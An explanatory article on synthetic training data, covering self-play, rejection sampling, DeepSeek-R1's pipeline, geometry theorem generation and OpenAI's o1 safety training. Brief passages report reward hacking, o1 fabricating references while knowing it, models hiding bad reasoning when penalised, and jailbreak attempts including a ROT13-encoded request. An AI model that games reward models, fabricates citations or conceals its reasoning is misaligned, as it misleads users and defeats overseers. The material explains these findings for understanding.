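# Synthetic training data: its part in AI progress and its use for rare or unprecedented situations

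## What synthetic data is and why AI developers use it

Synthetic data is training material produced by a model, program or simulator rather than recorded from people or the world. Examples include a computer-rendered image of a street and a textbook chapter that one language model writes to train another. The research group Epoch AI reported in its September 2025 forecast, *AI in 2030*, that the newest leading language models are widely believed to make heavy use of synthetic data. This is not known for certain because outsiders see little of what goes into those models. Some claims about synthetic data rest on a developer's own documents, others on staff remarks or press reports, and many on inference from outside.

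Most methods involve a generator, the model or program that produces the data, and a student, the model that trains on it. Often there is also a verifier, which checks whether the generated items are correct. The verifier can be a suite of software tests, a proof checker, a comparison with a known answer or another model acting as judge. One model can fill more than one of these roles. For example, a model that trains on its own attempts is both generator and student.

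### The stages of training

A language model learns from text cut into tokens, pieces that average about 0.8 of an English word. Pretraining runs the model through trillions of tokens and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to better predict each next token. Mid-training continues with a smaller, targeted selection, such as mathematics or code. Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour so that it answers questions and carries out tasks. Developers can add synthetic data at any of these stages.

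Distillation means training a student model on the outputs of another model, usually a stronger one. In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts at a task, a scoring rule grades them, and training adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. This requires a scoring rule that separates good results from bad, but no demonstrations of the right answer. The task, its tools, a starting state and the scoring rule together form an environment. A language model's attempts usually include a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text it writes before its answer, so a long training run generates an enormous amount of text.

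### Four kinds of synthetic data

In the most modest kind of synthetic data, a model rewrites an existing text in another style or format, which practitioners call rephrasing. *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (Tramel, 2026), a lecture by an NVIDIA researcher, gives the example of a sentence about California generating about 285 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2019, nearly a fifth of it from solar. The rewrite changes the wording and structure but keeps the state, year, amount and share.

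A generator can also write new text from a prompt, with no source document. For example, a developer can ask it for a chapter that teaches loops to beginning programmers. Both the facts and the mistakes in the chapter come from the generator's own parameters. Tramel describes Microsoft's Phi series, small models trained largely on textbook-style material like this, as the first serious attempt to use this approach in pretraining.

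Developers can also have a model generate solutions to problems and use a verifier to check them. In the simplest version, called rejection sampling, a model writes many solutions to a mathematics problem whose answer is known, and a program keeps only the solutions that reach that answer. Checking works especially well for code. In Tramel's example, a model translates a short Python function for Fibonacci numbers into C++, and anyone can run both programs to see if their outputs match.

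Developers can make training data by recording what happens in a simulated environment. A driving simulator can produce camera images of a crash without injuring anyone. On a mock computer with files, a command line and a broken program, developers can record an agent, meaning a model that acts through tools over many steps, as it tries to repair the program.

Developers mix these kinds of data in practice. For one NVIDIA dataset that Tramel describes, a model wrote an exam question based on a passage about a chemical reaction. A model then reasoned its way to an answer without seeing the passage, so it had to use what it already knew and couldn't copy the answer.

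### The supply of human text

The simplest reason to make synthetic data is to get more training text, which larger models need. Under a widely used rule, a given amount of computation produces the best model with about 20 tokens per parameter, or 1.4 trillion tokens for a model with 70 billion parameters. Developers often use far more, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on about ten times the amount the rule recommends. Epoch AI estimates that training datasets for leading language models grow by a factor of 2.7 each year.

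The stock of public, human-written text grows far more slowly than that. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated it at around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This "effective" stock counts only text good enough to train on, and is adjusted because a model can usefully train on the same text more than once. In 2022, the group had estimated a far smaller stock and projected that high-quality text would run out in 2024. It revised its estimates because other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can outperform curated collections and that several passes over the same text do little harm.

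The 2024 paper gave an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032 for the year in which training runs would use the whole stock. Training on more data per parameter would bring the date forward, to 2027 at five times the prescribed amount and to 2025 at a hundred times. In 2025, Epoch AI used nearly the same estimate of the stock, between 10^14 and 10^15 tokens, and forecast that developers could plausibly exhaust it before 2027 and would do so before 2030 on current trends. *A Stargate for Data*, Will DePue's July 2026 essay on data collection, still uses the figure of 300 trillion. All these dates are projections from the dataset sizes of known models, and developers don't have to disclose when they run out.

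The tenfold uncertainty about the stock shifts the date of exhaustion by little more than two years, because a dataset that grows by a factor of 2.7 a year grows tenfold in about two years and four months. The same arithmetic applies to any one-off addition. Epoch AI estimates that images, audio and video might enlarge the public stock tenfold or more, if training on them improves the abilities that developers care about. Training repeatedly on the same data would delay exhaustion by less. According to Tramel, repetition starts to hurt at roughly four passes for conventional models and two for mixture-of-experts models, a now dominant design that uses only part of the network for each token.

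The supply of generated text is not fixed in this way. OpenAI's models were already producing on the order of 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or tens of trillions a year, and Epoch AI took this as a plausible measure of how much the company could generate for training. This is an outside estimate of capacity and does not show that OpenAI trained on the output. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, is a more telling example. Epoch AI cites an estimate that its reasoning training started with tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems with checkable answers and led to trillions of generated tokens, roughly 100,000 for each original one.

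A large volume of synthetic data is useful only if models learn from it. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues thought that synthetic data had reliably improved abilities only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check. Carelessly training models on model output can also cause model collapse, a progressive loss of variety and accuracy.

### Coverage and the long tail

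Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an analysis of whether data shortages could hold AI back, distinguishes between the quantity of data (more of what a developer already has), its quality (better demonstrations of the same skills) and its coverage (knowledge and skills missing from the dataset altogether). More quantity does not necessarily improve coverage. A trillion more tokens of encyclopedia prose, for example, would not teach a model to run a factory machine. The paper's own example of missing coverage is financial modelling in a spreadsheet, where the finished spreadsheets are available but the steps an expert took to build them are not.

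Much of the data AI agents need is missing in this way. People publish the program that works, but seldom the hours of searching, failed commands and abandoned ideas that came before it. Long records of someone using tools to finish a task are therefore scarce on the web, even though such work is common. DePue extends the point to tacit knowledge and undocumented processes, which exist only inside organisations or in people's heads. He argues that even a perfectly efficient learner could not learn from data that does not exist.

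Complete coverage is hard because of the long tail, the many kinds of case that are each rare but together matter. Suppose a job presents 1,000 unusual kinds of case, each turning up once in every 10,000 occasions on average. Together they account for a tenth of the work. By chance, about 370 of these kinds will not appear in a log of 10,000 occasions. A log ten times as long would include nearly all of them, but with only about ten examples of each. DePue argues that data becomes more valuable further along this tail, since the last one per cent can separate a system that does most of a job from one that does all of it.

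### Rare, unrecorded and unprecedented cases

People often use "rare" for three different situations. In the strict sense, a rare event is one that people have recorded a few times, such as an unusual reaction to a drug. An unrecorded event happens, perhaps every day, but nobody has written it down. One example is the order in which an experienced accountant checks a set of books. An unprecedented event has never happened.

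Rare events and common but unrecorded events call for different remedies. For a rare event, a developer can generate variations on the few real records and hold some records back to test the result. For common events that nobody has recorded, a developer can either generate data or record the events. Companies do both. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training demonstrations, and mentions recording people's computer screens as another option. If a developer generates the material instead, an accountant can still check it for errors.

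For an unprecedented event, developers have no records to vary and no witnesses to consult. Forethought gives the example of a research technique that an AI system has just invented. Today's models learned about the Transformer, the design most of them use, from millions of posts, tutorials and pieces of code as well as the original paper. A new technique has no such body of writing, and a few write-ups would not be enough, because current models need many varied examples to learn a concept well. An AI system could generate those examples, though at considerable cost, and Forethought adds that models often learn less well from generated text than from human text.

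A generated example of an unprecedented situation is as valid as a recorded one would be if the rules that govern the situation are known exactly. Otherwise, the example is a guess, even if it looks realistic.

### The precedent from games

Board games are the clearest example of a domain whose rules are known exactly. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from databases of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning. AlphaZero then applied the same approach to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. It was given the rules and a network with random parameters, but no human games (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

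The network looks at a position and outputs a probability for each move, **p**, and a prediction of the result, v. A search procedure uses both to explore possible continuations and arrives at better-informed move probabilities, **π**. The program picks moves for both sides from **π** until the game ends, and the rules give the result z: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Training then adjusts the parameters θ to reduce

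l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second pulls the network's quick judgement of moves towards what the search found, and the third keeps the parameters small. The improved network then plays the next games. A system can learn from its own output in this way without merely repeating itself because the search adds calculation that the network alone had not done, and the final score comes from the rules rather than the network's estimate.

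The team used most of its hardware to make the data, with 5,000 specialised chips generating games and 64 chips of a newer type training on them. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training. In the fuller evaluation reported in *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), it won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish and lost six. It also rediscovered the twelve most popular human openings, which people had developed over centuries, from generated games alone.

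AlphaStar, DeepMind's player of the video game StarCraft II, learned partly from human games, though people sometimes cite it as a second system that trained only on generated data. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, first trained it to imitate people in 971,000 recorded games. Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players, and 44 days of games between AI agents then raised it above 99.8%. An earlier version, which DeepMind (2019) presented that January, had also started from human games.

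StarCraft also has known rules that can serve as a verifier, but good strategies to practise were hard to find. An agent faces about 10^26 possible actions at each step and takes thousands of steps before it learns if it has won. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries aircraft clumsily, it does worse, so training steers it away from them, and it is very unlikely to discover the long sequence of actions that would make aircraft effective. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the company's plain-language account of the work, put the chance of finding successful strategies without prior knowledge at almost nil.

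The team measured how much the human games contributed by training agents in a simplified setting with one map and one match-up. An agent trained without human data reached a rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" computer opponent. An agent that only imitated human play reached 936, and practice starting from imitation raised this only to 1,020. The rating rose to 1,400 when the team also penalised the agent for drifting from human play, and to 1,540 when it rewarded the agent for following strategies sampled from human games. The human games therefore mattered throughout training, because they supplied strategies that self-play would have missed or abandoned.

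Language models resemble AlphaStar more than AlphaZero. They first learn from a vast amount of human text, and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 are then trained with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI raises a version of the StarCraft problem for language models, which is that a model can only generate what its learned distribution of text contains, and some important abilities may lie outside it. But synthetic data can draw on more than the model itself, as AlphaZero's games drew on search and the rules of chess.

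## How checked model answers become training data for a stronger model

A language model that solves a problem only some of the time can still produce training data for a better model, as long as the developer can check which answers are right. Rejection sampling becomes a loop when the developer trains the model on the solutions that pass the check, then uses the improved model for the next round of attempts. The loop mostly adds reasoning traces. For example, it can turn an exam's list of final answers into worked solutions.

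### STaR

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of this loop, the Self-Taught Reasoner. The researchers used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and 9,741 multiple-choice common-sense questions that came with answers but no explanations. Ten worked examples in the prompt showed the model how to reason before answering. The model then wrote a reasoning trace and an answer for each question. The researchers discarded every trace that led to a wrong answer and fine-tuned GPT-J (trained it further) on the rest. The fine-tuned model wrote the traces for the next round. Each round of training started again from the original GPT-J to avoid overfitting, and the researchers stopped when scores levelled off.

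This simple loop eventually stalls because problems the model never solves contribute nothing to training. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the correct answer to each problem it failed, as a hint, and asked for reasoning that led to that answer. They then trained the model on this reasoning with the hint removed, as if it had found the solution unaided.

The final model answered 72.5% of the common-sense questions correctly, 12.5 percentage points more than GPT-J fine-tuned to answer without reasoning. A fine-tuned model 30 times larger scored 73.0%. On sums of numbers with up to five digits, accuracy reached 89.5% after 16 rounds. The original model had got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right when given only worked examples.

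STaR checks only the final answer, assuming that reasoning that leads to a right answer is usually better. But with five options per question, a blind guess passes one time in five, and the nonsensical reasoning before it enters the training data. The method also makes no use of failed attempts. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes a later variant, V-STaR, which pairs right solutions with wrong ones to train a verifier.

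### From rounds to continuous training

Reinforcement learning runs the same loop continuously. Instead of building a dataset and then training on it, the developer updates the model after each small batch of attempts, and the updated model makes the next batch. Zelikman and colleagues showed how close the two methods are. If the goal is to maximise the expected number of right answers J, the direction in which to adjust the model is

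∇J = Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) · ∇ log p(ŷᵢ, r̂ᵢ | xᵢ) ]

Here xᵢ is a problem and yᵢ is its known answer. The model generated the trace r̂ᵢ and the answer ŷᵢ, and p is the probability it assigns to them. The term 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) is one if the answer is right and zero if it is wrong, so wrong attempts add nothing to the sum, just as rejection sampling removes them from the dataset.

The Chinese company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning at a much larger scale, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sets out. It first trained a model called R1-Zero, starting from a pretrained model and using no demonstrations of how to reason. Each training step took 32 questions and 16 attempts at each. Simple rules scored the attempts: a program compared mathematical answers with the known ones and ran code against tests, with a further reward for correct formatting. Training then compared each attempt's reward rᵢ with the others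 for the same question:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)) / std(r₁, …, r₁₆)

A is called the advantage. A positive advantage makes an attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose that right answers score 1, wrong ones score 0, and one of 16 attempts is right. That attempt gets an advantage of about 3.9, and each of the others gets about −0.26. The model therefore learns from failures too, but a rare success has a much larger effect than any single failure. If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

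Over 10,400 training steps, or roughly 5 million attempts, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning traces also grew longer and included more checking and backtracking, which nobody had demonstrated to it.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its 800,000 samples

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To build the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct traces. People rewrote some in a conversational style, and another DeepSeek model rewrote more in the same style. The company trained a model on these and ran reinforcement learning again. It then sampled several answers to each of many problems from the resulting model and kept only the correct, readable ones, a method called rejection sampling.

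This produced about 600,000 reasoning samples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 other samples on subjects such as writing, translation and factual questions. Many of these samples were reused from an earlier model's training data. The full set has 804,745 samples, including 395,285 in mathematics and 211,129 in code. The samples average 5,355 tokens each, for a total of about 4.3 billion. DeepSeek trained a model on this set, then ran a final round of reinforcement learning.

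DeepSeek also trained other developers' open models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on the 800,000 samples. Even the smallest scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a far larger model not trained for long reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* tests whether the samples were necessary by comparing two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter model. The model scored 47.0% after reinforcement learning on its own attempts and 72.6% after distillation from DeepSeek-R1. Copying the stronger model's solutions also took much less computation than having the smaller model search for its own.

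*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a guide to post-training, calls this the clearest documentation of how to train a reasoning model. It notes that Alibaba followed the recipe for its larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi for MiMo. OpenAI has not published the complete recipes for o1 and o3.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, 200 attempts will produce 4 correct solutions on average, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. A developer who runs enough attempts can therefore get good solutions from a model that nearly always fails.

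But suppose the verifier also wrongly passes 1% of bad answers. It will let through about 2 of the 196 bad attempts, so the developer will keep about 6 solutions, and a third of them will be wrong.

More attempts do not help, because the right and wrong solutions increase together. If p is the success rate, f is the share of bad answers that pass, and the verifier accepts every right answer, the wrong share of the kept data is

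(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)

If the verifier passes 1% of wrong answers (f = 1%), the wrong share of accepted answers is about 1% for a problem that the model solves half the time, and 91% for one that it solves once in a thousand attempts. The errors are concentrated in the hardest problems, which are often the most useful for training. If a better verifier passed only one wrong answer in 10,000, the wrong share for a problem that the model solves 2% of the time would fall from a third to about 0.5%.

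Developers therefore work on the verifier as well as the generator. DeepSeek collected 7,655 programming-contest problems whose official tests were not public, so it had a model write programs that generated test cases for checking model-written solutions. It then used people's past submissions to check the tests. It threw out any test that a correct submission failed, and from the rest selected tests that exposed the faults in incorrect submissions.

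### Tasks without a reliable verifier

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its reinforcement learning data because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. Writing and open-ended advice are even harder to check because they have no single right answer. For these, the company trained a reward model, a network that predicts how good an answer is. The reward model's training data was also partly synthetic. DeepSeek had a model compare each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order, and kept 66,000 pairs in which one answer was clearly better.

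A model in training can learn to exploit the weaknesses of such a judge by finding answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this risk grows with more training against the reward model, so the company used the reward model only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps. It also relied on supervised examples that people had checked. In that round, the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, while the AIME score barely changed. A language model also judges the answers in AlpacaEval, which makes the improvement less certain.

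Unfinished work is hard to judge too, even in mathematics. DeepSeek tried rewarding each step of a solution, but found it difficult to define a step or to tell reliably whether one was correct. It also tried a tree search like AlphaZero's, in which a second network estimates how promising a partial answer is. Text has far more possible continuations than chess, and the company could not train an estimator good enough for the model to keep improving. Scoring only the finished answer worked better than either method.

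### Can a model learn anything new from its own output?

A theorem called the data processing inequality seems to rule it out. Let W be whatever a developer wants the model to learn about, such as the true answers to a set of problems. Let X be the data that the developer already has, and Y new text made from X without further access to W. Then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Rewriting X or sampling from a model trained on it can lose information about W but can never add any. By this argument, synthetic data is at best a copy of what the developer started with.

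One reply is that the theorem applies only when Y depends on W through X alone, and a verifier breaks that condition. When a program checks attempts against an answer key, its choice of which to keep depends on the key, which may contain information the model didn't have. But the verifier adds little information. For a problem with a 2% success rate, each verdict carries at most 0.14 bits on average, so 200 verdicts carry at most 28 bits. A kept solution may run to thousands of tokens, and nearly all of its content comes from the model.

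This reply does not fully explain systems like AlphaZero, whose only outside information was the rules of the game. The rules and the learning algorithm fit in a short program. Algorithmic information theory measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it, so a fixed computation can add little more than the length of its own code. By this measure, the trained network should contain almost no information, yet it plays chess better than any person.

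Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace the paradox to an assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer could deduce all of chess from the rules and would learn nothing from AlphaZero's games. Real models have limited computation, so the authors define information relative to a limit T. They consider every model that can run within T and choose the one, P\*, that gives the shortest total description of the data X. The description has two parts:

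- **Epiplexity**, S_T(X) = |P\*|, is the length of the model itself. It measures the structure that an observer with this much computation can learn.
- **Time-bounded entropy**, H_T(X) = E[log 1/P\*(X)], is the length of what the model still cannot predict. To this observer it looks like noise.

Computation can increase both. Finzi and colleagues showed this by training language models on cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of 64 cells, either on or off, with a fixed rule that updates every cell from its own state and those of its two neighbours. The models saw a random starting row and had to predict the row after 48 updates. Rule 15 produced a pattern so simple that training soon finished. Rule 30 produced what looked like noise, and the models made no progress. Rule 54 produced complex but partly predictable patterns, and the models kept learning. The three rules are equally short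 and take the same amount of computation to run, but only rule 54 gave the models much to learn.

The same idea applies to the problem with a 2% success rate. The model could already produce a correct solution, but finding one took 200 attempts and a check. Training on that solution lets the model find it with less computation next time. Epiplexity does not measure whether the learned structure is useful for any particular task, so a developer still has to choose suitable problems and a good verifier.

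The objection still has some force when a model is too weak to ever succeed, because there is then no solution to keep. In DeepSeek's early attempts, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve general models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters on AIME problems, while larger models improved a lot. Size was not the only factor, since a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 through reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for the conventionally trained version.

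### Inventing the problems as well

The loop needs problems, and in some fields few exist in a form that a program can check. Geometry was one of these. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, got round the shortage with AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that learned from invented theorems. The team generated each problem and its proof together, so it did not need to sample attempts and reject the failures:

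1. A program drew nearly a billion random starting configurations of points, lines and circles.
2. A symbolic engine, which applies fixed rules of deduction, worked out every fact that it could about each configuration.
3. For each fact, the program traced the deductions backwards to find the smallest set of starting conditions and steps that led to it. The conditions and the fact became a problem, and the steps became its proof.

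The engine followed valid rules, so every proof was correct. But a model trained only on the engine's deductions would just learn to do what the engine already did. Hard geometry problems often need an auxiliary construction, a new point or line that the problem does not mention. To prove that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, for example, one can add the midpoint of its base. The team found such steps in its own data by looking for proofs that depended on a point the theorem's statement did not need. They moved that point out of the problem and into the proof, so that the model had to learn to introduce it.

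After removing duplicates, the team had over 100 million theorems, about 9% of them with auxiliary constructions. They trained a language model on the full set and then fine-tuned it on that 9%. When AlphaGeometry attempts a problem, the engine deduces what it can, and the model suggests a construction whenever the engine gets stuck. The system solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), none of which appeared in the generated data. The engine alone solved 14, or 18 with human-written rules of thumb. When trained on a fifth of the data, the system still solved 21.

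Those 30 problems were ones that AlphaGeometry's formal language could express. AlphaGeometry solved 54% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. Its successor solved 84%, according to *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025). The successor's training set was about ten times larger and more varied, but the team also extended the language, sped up the engine, and replaced both the language model and the search method, so the result does not show how much the extra data contributed.

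ByteDance's Seed-Geometry, described in *Seed-Prover* (2025), relied less on chance because its developers used statistics from more than 20 years of competition problems to guide the generator towards the kinds of problem that people set. In just over seven days it found over 230 million different problems that needed auxiliary constructions, compared with about 9 million in AlphaGeometry's set. The data came to 38 billion tokens. Seed-Geometry solved 43 of 50 IMO problems, one more than AlphaGeometry2. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports a larger set of 6 billion problems, generated by another system, TongGeometry.

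For other branches of mathematics, ByteDance trained a model called Seed-Prover on its own checked attempts. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. The reward is 1 for an accepted proof and 0 otherwise. The developers left out problems that the model already proved more than a quarter of the time. For problems too hard to prove in one pass, they had a model write easier variants and trained on these as well, so that Seed-Prover would have some successes to learn from. At the 2025 IMO, the two ByteDance systems together proved five of the six problems.

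A proof checker almost eliminates the false passes in the worked example above, but it can only check the formal statement it receives. If the translation from ordinary language is wrong, a valid proof may be for the wrong problem. Chervonyi and colleagues used a language model to translate 44 geometry problems, and it succeeded on 33.

### Quantity against selection

A developer with a working generator has to decide how many examples to make and which to keep. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, tested these choices one at a time in more than 1,000 experiments for OpenThoughts, a project to build open training data for reasoning models. In each experiment, they generated 31,600 examples with one recipe, fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on them, and measured its scores in mathematics, code and science.

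For code, taking questions from the two best sources gave an average score of 41.3, compared with 36.4 for a mixture of sixteen. Picking questions that a model rated as difficult, or that drew long answers, also helped. Variety in the answers could partly replace variety in the questions, since asking the generator for 16 answers to each question worked about as well as collecting more questions. The best generator was Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which produced better students than DeepSeek-R1 did, although it scored lower than DeepSeek-R1 on several of the same tests.

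Surprisingly, checking the answers brought no significant benefit. In mathematics, student models trained on answers that a GPT model had verified scored 61.4, while those trained on a random selection of the same size scored 64.8. Unlike in the worked example, a strong model was teaching a weaker one, so most answers were probably right before any checking. A trace with a wrong final answer may still contain useful reasoning, and a strict filter can remove the hardest questions along with the errors. Guha and colleagues did not study reinforcement learning, where the verdict on each answer is the whole training signal.

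Scores rose as the team increased the dataset from 316 examples to 31,600, and they used the best recipe to make a final set of 1.2 million. The resulting model averaged 55.3 across twelve tests, compared with 42.9 for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size.

By contrast, *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025), short for "less is more", appears to show that a small, carefully chosen set of examples can train a model better than a much larger one. The researchers started with tens of millions of mathematics problems and removed those that a small model could solve in a few attempts. They then kept only problems that even strong reasoning models often failed, and balanced the topics, which left 817. They gathered correct solutions from people and from models including DeepSeek-R1, and chose the ones with the clearest structure and the most checking. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter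 model on these 817 examples raised its AIME 2024 score from 16.5% to 57.1%. The same model reached 50.2% when trained on 114,000 examples from an earlier OpenThoughts dataset, and only 6.5% with 100,000 from a collection of shorter solutions.

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the lead over the OpenThoughts data amounts to about two of them. The gain over the starting model is too large to dismiss as a difference of a few problems. Ye and colleagues argue that the model already had the mathematical knowledge and needed only a few good demonstrations of how to use it. To test this, they trained an older model of the same size, with weaker mathematical pretraining, on the same 817 examples, and it reached only 10.0%.

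Both projects found that selection makes each example more valuable, but they do not establish that a few hundred examples are enough in general. When used to train the 7-billion-parameter model that Guha and colleagues chose, their larger dataset gave better results than LIMO's. LIMO's dataset also took more work to build than its size suggests. Strong models sifted the millions of candidate problems, and some of the solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason from millions of its own attempts.

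## What is known about generated data in o1, o3 and GPT-5

OpenAI has published much less about its training data than DeepSeek has. It released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and the full model that December, followed by o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025. The only use of generated data it has described in detail is training its o-series models to follow its safety rules. For everything else, outsiders have a few remarks by OpenAI staff, some press reports and their own inferences.

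### The o1 system card

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), which describes how the company tested the model and what risks it found, also briefly lists the pretraining data for o1 and a smaller version, o1-mini. The list includes public data such as web pages, scientific literature and "reasoning data"; private data from partners, such as paywalled archives; and custom datasets developed in-house. It does not mention model-generated text. Models may have produced some of the reasoning data or the in-house datasets, but OpenAI did not say who or what produced them.

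The list covers only pretraining. OpenAI also wrote that it trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, through which the model learned to try different strategies and recognise its mistakes. This training uses the model's own attempts, so in that sense o1 learned from synthetic data. But OpenAI did not disclose which problems it set, how it scored the attempts or whether it saved the good ones to train later models.

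One part of the card covers the unusual situation in which o1 receives contradictory instructions. OpenAI collected examples of these conflicts and trained o1 to put system messages above a developer's messages, and a developer's above a user's. It did not specify whether people or models wrote the examples. In one test, a system message told the model to act as a mathematics tutor and not give away an answer, and a user tried to trick it into doing so. o1 resisted 95% of the time, compared with 33% for GPT-4o. The training did not help in every test. When a developer's message was used to try to extract a forbidden phrase, o1 resisted 70% of the time and GPT-4o 82%.

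The card explicitly describes only one use of synthetic data, which is in testing. OpenAI ran o1-preview on about 100,000 synthetic ChatGPT prompts and used GPT-4o to check the reasoning traces and answers for signs of deception. GPT-4o flagged 180 of 102,443 responses, or 0.17%. In 43 of these, o1-preview had made something up and its trace showed signs that it knew this, mostly when a user asked for references that it could not look up. At that rate, a test with 1,000 prompts would find no such case about two times in three, so generating prompts in bulk makes rare behaviour much easier to find. The measured rate is less certain, because it depends on how closely the synthetic prompts resemble real conversations and because GPT-4o had been right only 92% of the time on a small set of known examples.

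### Deliberative alignment

Fifteen days after the date on the system card, OpenAI published a detailed account of generated data in o1's training. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company taught its o-series models the text of its safety policies and how to reason about them before answering.

In older methods, people or AI judges use a policy to label answers as good or bad, and the model trains on the labels without seeing the policy. It has to work out the rules from examples, which takes a lot of data and can fail on unfamiliar requests. Guan and colleagues add a practical problem: as models become more capable, fewer people are qualified to label their answers. The new method needs no human-written reasoning or answers. It works as follows, with some details from Rodriguez (2025), in *Inside Deliberative Alignment*, a summary of the paper:

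1. The developers start with a reasoning model that they have trained to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They take conversations that end in a possibly sensitive request and label each with a category, such as extremism, self-harm or illicit behaviour.
3. They put the written policy in the model's instructions. The whole policy is very long, so the model gets the relevant category in full and summaries of the others. The text defines terms and sets out when to comply, when to refuse and when to give a "safe completion", a helpful but limited answer on a sensitive subject.
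4. The model writes a reasoning trace that cites the policy, then an answer.
5. A judge model, which also has the policy, scores each trace and answer. The developers keep only the high-scoring ones.
6. They remove the policy from the kept examples and fine-tune the model on what remains.
7. They continue with reinforcement learning, in which the judge scores the model's new answers against the policy.

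Removing the policy in step 6 is what makes the model learn it. Let x be the user's request, s the policy text, c the reasoning trace and a the answer. The generator draws its examples from p(c, a | x, s), with the policy in view. Fine-tuning then adjusts the student's parameters θ to reduce

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(c, a | x)

where the sum runs over the examples that the judge accepted. The policy s does not appear in this formula, so the student can match the examples only by storing the relevant rules in its parameters. Researchers call this context distillation. It also avoids the problem of a model learning only from itself, because the policy is outside information that people wrote. The generated traces turn it into many worked applications.

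In the reinforcement learning stage, the judge sees the answer but not the reasoning trace. *Deliberative alignment*, an explainer from the AI safety course provider BlueDot Impact, says this is because a model penalised for bad reasoning may learn to hide it and still act badly. In *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares this to a history teacher who graded pupils' reflections on how they had done their homework. The pupils claimed to have sought out original sources when they had used Wikipedia. The judge does see the traces in step 5, when it selects examples for fine-tuning, so the method reduces this pressure but does not remove it.

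OpenAI's own summary, *Deliberative alignment* (2024), shows how o1 handled a disguised request. The user had encoded a question with ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and told the model to answer without printing the decoded text. The question was how to take untraceable payments for a pornographic website so that the police could not find the owner. In its reasoning trace, o1 decoded the message and noted that the user seemed to be trying to get round the policy. It reasoned that running such a site might be legal but that evading the police suggested otherwise, and it refused.

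### Results on familiar and unfamiliar requests

The system card compares models trained this way with GPT-4o.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids unsafe answers to difficult requests | 71.3% | 93.4% | 92% |
| Avoids unsafe answers in toxic real conversations | 94.5% | 97.1% | 98% |
| Answers harmless requests that sound dangerous | 92.4% | 97.6% | 94% |
| Avoids unsafe answers to text with images | 99% | not tested | 96% |
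| Answers harmless requests with images | 48% | not tested | 96% |

o1 improved most where GPT-4o had done badly. With images, o1 refused far fewer harmless requests but gave slightly more unsafe answers. A program graded the responses. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the generated safety data from that of o1's other training. Guan and colleagues tested parts of the method separately, however, and concluded that fine-tuning gives the model a strong initial tendency to reason about safety, which reinforcement learning then refines.

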